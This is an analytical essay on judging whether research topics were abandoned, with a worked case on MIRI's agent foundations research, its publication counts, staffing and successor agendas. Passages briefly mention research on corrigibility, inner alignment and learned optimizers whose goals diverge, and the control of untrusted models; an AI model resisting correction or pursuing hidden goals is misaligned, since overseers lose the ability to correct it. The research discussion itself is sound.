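Evidence can also count strongly against abandonment. Suppose most of the core authors are working on the question under another name, and this is ten times more likely if the topic wasn't abandoned than if it was. The odds of abandonment, which were 0.375 after the count halved, then fall to 0.0375, or a probability of about 4%.

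Multiplying the ratios assumes independence within each group. Among abandoned topics, a halved count must not make it more likely that the core authors have stopped, and the same must hold among topics that weren't abandoned. But the two are connected, because the core authors wrote many of the papers and the count fell partly because they stopped. The table avoids this problem by taking its 80% and 10% only from topics whose count had already halved. Using percentages for all topics would count some of the evidence twice. If the authors' departure fully explains the fall, the halved count adds nothing, and the ratio of 8 alone gives 67%.

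The error can be much larger when several counts fall together. If conference papers, preprints and forum posts all halve, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each fall raises the probability of abandonment from 20% to 46%. But a single change of name could cause all three falls. Together they would then provide little more evidence than one fall, and the probability should stay near 27%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. With the two ratios from the example, a starting probability of 5% rises to 39%, while one of 50% rises to 92%. A better starting probability would come from listing topics whose counts halved ten years ago and checking how many of those topics people had really abandoned. Until someone does this, it is more honest to show the result for several starting probabilities.

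### When a fall is good evidence

With ten possible explanations, it is easy to excuse any decline. But others can check a claim that the work "moved inside the companies" or "goes by another name now." If a careful search finds no evidence for the claim, that explanation becomes less likely and abandonment more likely.

Suppose that after a fall in counts, someone assigns a probability of 40% to a new name, 20% to abandonment and 40% to all other explanations combined. They search for successor terms with a method that would find a real one 90% of the time, then check the other explanations with a method that would succeed 80% of the time. Both searches find nothing. The remaining weights are 4 for a new name, 20 for abandonment and 8 for everything else. The probability of abandonment has risen to 20/32, or 63%, although nobody has found direct evidence for it.

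The fall itself can also be strong evidence of abandonment. It is most convincing when the number of papers drops as well as the share, when the topic was large enough to rule out chance, and when the count stays low for several years in a corpus whose inclusion rules haven't changed. Growth in related topics at the same venues strengthens the evidence, since a fault in the data would probably have affected them too. If a fall that met all these conditions were ten times as likely for abandoned topics as for others, it would raise the probability of abandonment from 20% to about 71%, even without looking up any authors.

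Some explanations also fit particular topics poorly. Klinger and co-authors expect the results that companies keep private to be mostly applied, so secrecy is a weak explanation for a decline in abstract theory. A method that never worked well enough to use is unlikely to have been absorbed into ordinary practice. A move to a new venue can't explain a decline that began years before that venue existed.

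The case for abandonment is strongest when counts fall and stay low in several sources, core authors say they gave up, no newcomers join, and everyone still regards the problem as unsolved. Requiring certainty would be unreasonable because a revival is always possible. It is enough to say that people abandoned the question during a stated period, and to name the discovery or new resource that would be a reason to look again.

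## Worked case: did agent foundations research decline?

In Silva's study of ten conferences, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, but the number of papers on the topic hardly changed. The nonprofit that built the field parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, though a fellowship was still recruiting people to work on the topic in autumn 2026.

### What the topic covers and who built it

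The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its first research agenda, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", in 2014. In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, and several colleagues wrote that understanding "embedded agency" had been one of its main priorities since 2014.

An AI system that acts in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, whereas a Go program reasons about a small board outside itself. The system is much smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and it may have to reason about its own workings. Its parts may also work against each other. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly leave out these complications.

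MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) divides the organisation's alignment research into five categories, one of which covers how an agent can model a world that contains it. This includes "logical uncertainty", where an agent has all the facts it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from them. MIRI addressed part of this problem with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It also worked on decision theory, corrigibility and the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting a system that relies on formal proof to trust a successor that reasons the same way.

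Soares calls the aim of this research "deconfusion", by which he means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He valued logical induction mainly as a sign that people understood a question slightly better, and didn't expect machine learning researchers to use it. A topic with this aim will do badly on any measure that depends on other researchers applying its results.

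The definition of agent foundations has also changed. The original agenda, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, had a section on value learning (how a system could learn what people want), but most studies now classify value learning under other topics. In November 2018, MIRI edited its research plans to replace "naturalized world-models" with "embedded world-models", because the researcher Scott Garrabrant had changed his terminology. Anyone searching for early work on that problem needs both terms.

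### Six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025

Silva reports agent foundations papers as a yearly share of safety papers, so we can calculate the counts. The share was 17.6% of 34 papers in 2020, which is six papers. It was 0.6% of 1,282 papers in 2025, which must be eight, since seven would round to 0.5% and nine to 0.7%. The study has 37 agent foundations papers in total, which leaves 23 for the four years in between, or just under six a year.

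| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations papers | 6 | 8 |
| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| 95% Wilson interval for that share | 8% to 34% | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.086% | 0.040% |

The fall in the topic's share of safety papers is too large to be due to chance. The top of the 2025 interval is only about a seventh of the bottom of the 2020 interval. Silva's narrow definition of safety can't explain the fall either. Adding 20 robustness papers on image classifiers to the 2020 total, as in the earlier example, would lower agent foundations' share that year to 11%, still far above 0.6%.

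The fall in agent foundations' share comes entirely from growth in other topics. The field would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share, which was always unlikely because few people can do the work. Soares wrote that MIRI had only known how to speed up its earlier research by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to its newer projects. Far more people can red-team a chatbot than can do either kind of MIRI research.

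The topic's share of all accepted papers fell by about half, and this smaller fall could be due to chance. Of the 27,106 papers accepted in the two years, 6,946 (25.6%) were from 2020. If the topic's underlying share had been the same in both years, each of its 14 papers would have had a 25.6% probability of coming from 2020, and six or more would have come from that year about 12% of the time.

The count shows no decline, but it is too small to rule one out. Six papers in one year and eight in another are compatible with anything from a 60% fall in the underlying rate to a nearly fivefold rise. The average of about six a year over the whole period makes a steady rate more plausible. A steady rate would be less plausible if most of the 23 papers from the middle years came from a single year, but the published figures don't break them down by year.

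Silva's series starts in 2020, so it may also have missed a peak between 2013 and 2017. In its 2024 strategy update, posted on the EA Forum, MIRI says that agent foundations became its focus in 2013 and that it shifted its main effort to other research in 2017.

### Do the papers belong to the same tradition?

No human checked the topic labels of the 37 papers. Silva calls the group "Agent Foundations & Alignment Theory", so it could include theoretical papers that didn't fit any other topic. For example, one of the 34 safety papers from 2020 draws on Indigenous epistemologies to discuss the control of advanced AI. Silva doesn't say which topic it was assigned to, but a classifier could easily have put a philosophical paper like that in agent foundations. Adding or removing one paper would have changed the topic's 2020 share by about three percentage points.

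Silva's labels aren't public yet, but outsiders can check the 27 agent foundations papers in the three-conference tracker. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of them, though one person could probably do it in a day by sorting them into three groups:

- papers that build on MIRI's agenda, on logical induction or on later forum work;
- papers that address one of the same problems but come from economics, philosophy or theoretical computer science and cite none of that work;
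- papers that have the label by mistake.

If most of them belonged to the second group, the steady count would show that people were working on the questions, but it would be poor evidence that the tradition that started at MIRI and on the forums had survived.

There is some reason to expect few papers in the first group. Soares complained that AI had no venue for a result whose main message was that its authors had become a little less confused about something. He said his own academic papers had explained this badly, and that he no longer spent much time writing papers. The standard introduction to the subject, Garrabrant and Abram Demski's "Embedded Agency", is a series of forum posts. Conferences probably never published more than a small part of this research.

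### The missing forum count

Agent foundations research developed on forums, so forum posts should be its best record. But nobody seems to have published yearly counts of posts with LessWrong's tags for agent foundations, embedded agency and decision theory, or of the people who write them. We therefore can't yet tell from forum data whether the research declined.

The method used earlier for iterated amplification would supply one. Posts tagged only "decision theory" would need a separate column, because many people discuss decision puzzles without any interest in alignment.

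The most useful comparison would count MIRI's employees separately from other authors. If the topic depended on MIRI, the number of other authors should have dropped soon after its team left in June 2024. Otherwise, that number should have stayed about the same, and former MIRI employees should still be writing about the topic. Comparing the two years before June 2024 with the two years after would be fair, since both periods follow the large increase in AI posts in 2022.

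### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI's own posts give a fairly complete account of how it moved away from agent foundations.

| Date | Change at MIRI |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Makes agent foundations its focus, along with helping alignment research get started elsewhere |
| 2017 | Shifts its main effort to new research that involves more engineering |
| November 2018 | Announces that it will keep most results private by default |
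| Late 2020 and 2021 | Begins to scale back alignment research |
| 2023 | Begins to move into governance research and raising public awareness |
| 2024 | Makes policy and communications its top priority, and parts with the Agent Foundations team |

At the time of the 2017 change, MIRI (2017) said that it was still working on its agent foundations agenda while exploring new directions. Soares described the new projects as approaching the same sort of problem from new angles. They included a search for alternatives to the way current AI systems learn that would be designed from the start to be easy to understand. The team wrote much of the software in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Whether the topic shrank at MIRI after 2017 therefore depends on whether these projects count as agent foundations.

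The policy on publication was stricter than ordinary academic caution. Under it, a result stayed inside MIRI unless someone made an explicit decision to release it, usually because release would bring a particular safety benefit. Soares gave two main reasons:

- Explaining half-formed ideas takes time away from research, and few outsiders would find them useful.
- A better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody can easily tell in advance which insights will. Researchers said that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they could have an idea first and worry about its consequences later.

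He illustrated the second reason with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't speed it up, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory can't by itself recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own results would resemble.

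Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get comments from outsiders and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting. The policy also makes MIRI's research harder to count, so a fall in its publications after 2018 would be weak evidence that it was doing less research.

But secrecy explains only a little here. Although MIRI withheld the technical details of its newer projects, its 2018 fundraising post still listed recent public work on agent foundations. Secrecy also can't have caused the fall in Silva's figures, because the number of papers didn't fall.

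Staffing data are incomplete. In 2017, MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff over the following two years, and by its 2018 fundraiser it had a net gain of two. Neither figure separates agent foundations from the newer projects. In 2018, Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected the new research to end soon, and he hoped that it might eventually help with every basic alignment problem. About two years later, MIRI began scaling back its alignment research. Some researchers continued with research directions they had chosen themselves, but MIRI's research leaders thought none of these promising enough to focus on.

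MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, now doubted that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing. Before deciding to part ways, MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding.

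In this explanation, MIRI cites the time available and doesn't claim that anyone had solved the problems or shown them to be pointless, so its decision might seem closer to a pause than to abandonment. A reader of the announcement similarly asked why MIRI, if it wanted a halt in AI development, wouldn't support the research that people would need to do during the halt.

A MIRI employee replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though they might sponsor other alignment research. This suggests the leaders were judging the topic as well as the deadline. The employee personally thought it was good that the work existed.

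### Where the researchers went

The team's members lost their employer, which is different from choosing another subject. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the team's departure, and then looking for grants and jobs. A researcher would publish less in such a year even without losing interest in the subject.

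A reader who was helping the team find a new legal home expected the arrangement to work for most of its members. The members hadn't agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and another reader thought individual projects under one umbrella organisation would be a better start. But people working separately are harder to find than a named team, and headcounts by organisation, such as Stephen McAleese's, omit them unless someone adds them individually.

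Demski appears to have stayed with the topic. The MATS fellowship's theory track for autumn 2026 includes an agent foundations group under a mentor listed as Abram, almost certainly Demski. The group's central question is when one learning system with limited reasoning power should come to trust another. This closely resembles the old problem of how a system could trust its successor, with learning in place of formal proof.

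One author is a small sample. We would learn more about the state of the topic from a short email to each former team member, asking what they had worked on in the past year, than from another year of conference papers.

### What continues, and under which names

The MATS track runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026 and has six groups. Only Demski's is labelled agent foundations, but another seeks a theory of intelligence that can describe agents that model, threaten or merge with one another, which is close to the original subject. The other four work on explaining neural networks mathematically, how networks represent the world, AI welfare, and improving AI systems' reasoning about questions with no clear right answer. MATS expects many of the track's fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends, so their papers may take a year or more to appear.

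AI Safety Tracker's calendar *Upcoming AI safety events* lists ILIAD, a theoretical alignment conference planned for 3 to 7 August 2026 in Berkeley, with more than 100 researchers expected. That number comes from an announcement and spans six subjects, including debate and scalable oversight, so it is weak evidence of how many people work on agent foundations. The listing is better evidence that the organisers still considered agent foundations active enough to advertise.

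Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review lists "agent foundations" as an active agenda, one of nine in its theory section. The entry covers philosophical clarity and mathematical definitions of agency, decision theory and related ideas. Several problems from MIRI's early work have their own entries, though the matches below are approximate.

| Problem in MIRI's early work | Closest agenda in the 2025 review |
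|---|---|
| What agents are and how they should decide | Agent foundations |
| How a system can change itself without losing its goals | Tiling agents |
| How to keep a system willing to accept correction | Corrigibility |
| What happens to a system's goals when its concepts change | Natural abstractions, a theory of how systems form concepts and translate between them |
| How a system can learn what people value | Formal models of assistants that learn human preferences |

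A count of the first entry alone would omit four of these five problems. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents covering both humans and AI, also has a separate entry. The review names only eight people for natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda combined, though it doesn't claim to list everyone.

### A remnant, or a field that dispersed?

Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared" as safety research turned to large language models. Some people outside MIRI take its decision not to spend money on this research as further evidence that the work wasn't worth doing. One forum commenter pointed out that MIRI still had plenty of money, and argued that its long experience should give its choice some weight.

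Another commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about the work MIRI had funded, but thought their judgement shouldn't be extended to all agent foundations research. This commenter was optimistic about newer lines of work: natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics (which studies the structure a system needs in order to predict its surroundings) and agents with incomplete preferences. If this commenter is right, the field has moved into related mathematics, and MIRI's departure matters much less.

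Part of that argument is evidence against dispersal. As far as the commenter knew, Soares and Yudkowsky had been aware of only natural abstractions. If so, the other lines mostly developed separately from MIRI's agenda. They may attract the same kind of mathematician, but singular learning theory is mainly about how neural networks learn. Adding all its papers to the agent foundations total would make a small, steady topic appear to grow without any increase in work on the original questions.

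Inner alignment is more plausibly an offshoot of agent foundations. Soares listed "subsystem alignment", the problem of parts that work against the whole, among the problems MIRI had helped to state. In its 2018 fundraising post, MIRI described a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, "The Inner Alignment Problem", as a larger result than the recent agent foundations work listed there. The paper came out the following year as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. LessWrong now has hundreds of posts on inner alignment, and researchers study a closely related question in real models through experiments on goal misgeneralisation. At least one part of agent foundations has therefore grown well beyond the original field.

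Some of MIRI's ideas may also have become so familiar that people no longer name their source. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave the personal opinion that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency in AI. An employee has reason to think well of colleagues, but anyone could test the claim by comparing mentions with citations for "embedded agency", "logical induction" and "functional decision theory".

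The remnant reading fits the research that still uses the topic's name, which is a tiny part of the field. But it wrongly suggests that the topic's share shrank because fewer papers were published, when the conference record shows no such drop. The dispersal reading is right about inner alignment and probably about corrigibility. Its weakest claim is that every mathematical approach to alignment descends from MIRI's agenda.

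### A verdict for each measure

| Measure | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safety papers | 17.6% in 2020, 0.6% in 2025 | Collapsed |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.086% in 2020, 0.040% in 2025 | May have halved, but chance could explain it |
| Number of conference papers | Six in 2020, eight in 2025, 37 in six years | No sign of a fall, though a moderate one could be hidden |
| Forum posts and authors | No published yearly count | Unknown |
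| Citations | No published yearly count for the founding work | Unknown |
| Staff | MIRI's team left in June 2024, and at least one member appears to continue | Fell at MIRI, unknown elsewhere |
| Funding | Mostly general support to MIRI, which could spend it on any of its work | Unknown |
| Belief | Low ratings in the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and growing pessimism among MIRI's leaders | Low, with a documented fall only at MIRI |

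The low ratings don't mean that researchers had forgotten the topic. In the 2025 expert survey, more people rated embedded agency than rated the control of untrusted models, and on average they leaned slightly towards calling embedded agency important.

Growth in the total alone explains the falling share in the conference figures. The name "agent foundations" covers less than it used to because the field split into smaller topics. Secrecy may have hidden some work after 2018, and the loss of an employer probably slowed some of the team's research in 2024.

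Agent foundations was not abandoned, because at least the MATS group still works on its questions, under whatever name. The narrower claim that MIRI gave up agent foundations is well supported. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, ended its support for the agent foundations team in June 2024 and publicly explained why. According to a member of its communications staff on the EA Forum, MIRI still did some alignment research later that year, "though much less than before".

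Two developments could bring institutional support back. A long halt in AI development would remove the objection that the work is too slow. AI systems that could do much of the theoretical research themselves would also help, and the reader who was looking for a home for the team wanted the field to be ready for them. In either case, the recovery would depend on somebody continuing to work on the subject until then. If Demski's group closed and none of the other former members were still working on these problems, the case that the field had been abandoned would be much stronger, even if conferences still accepted six papers a year labeled "agent foundations".
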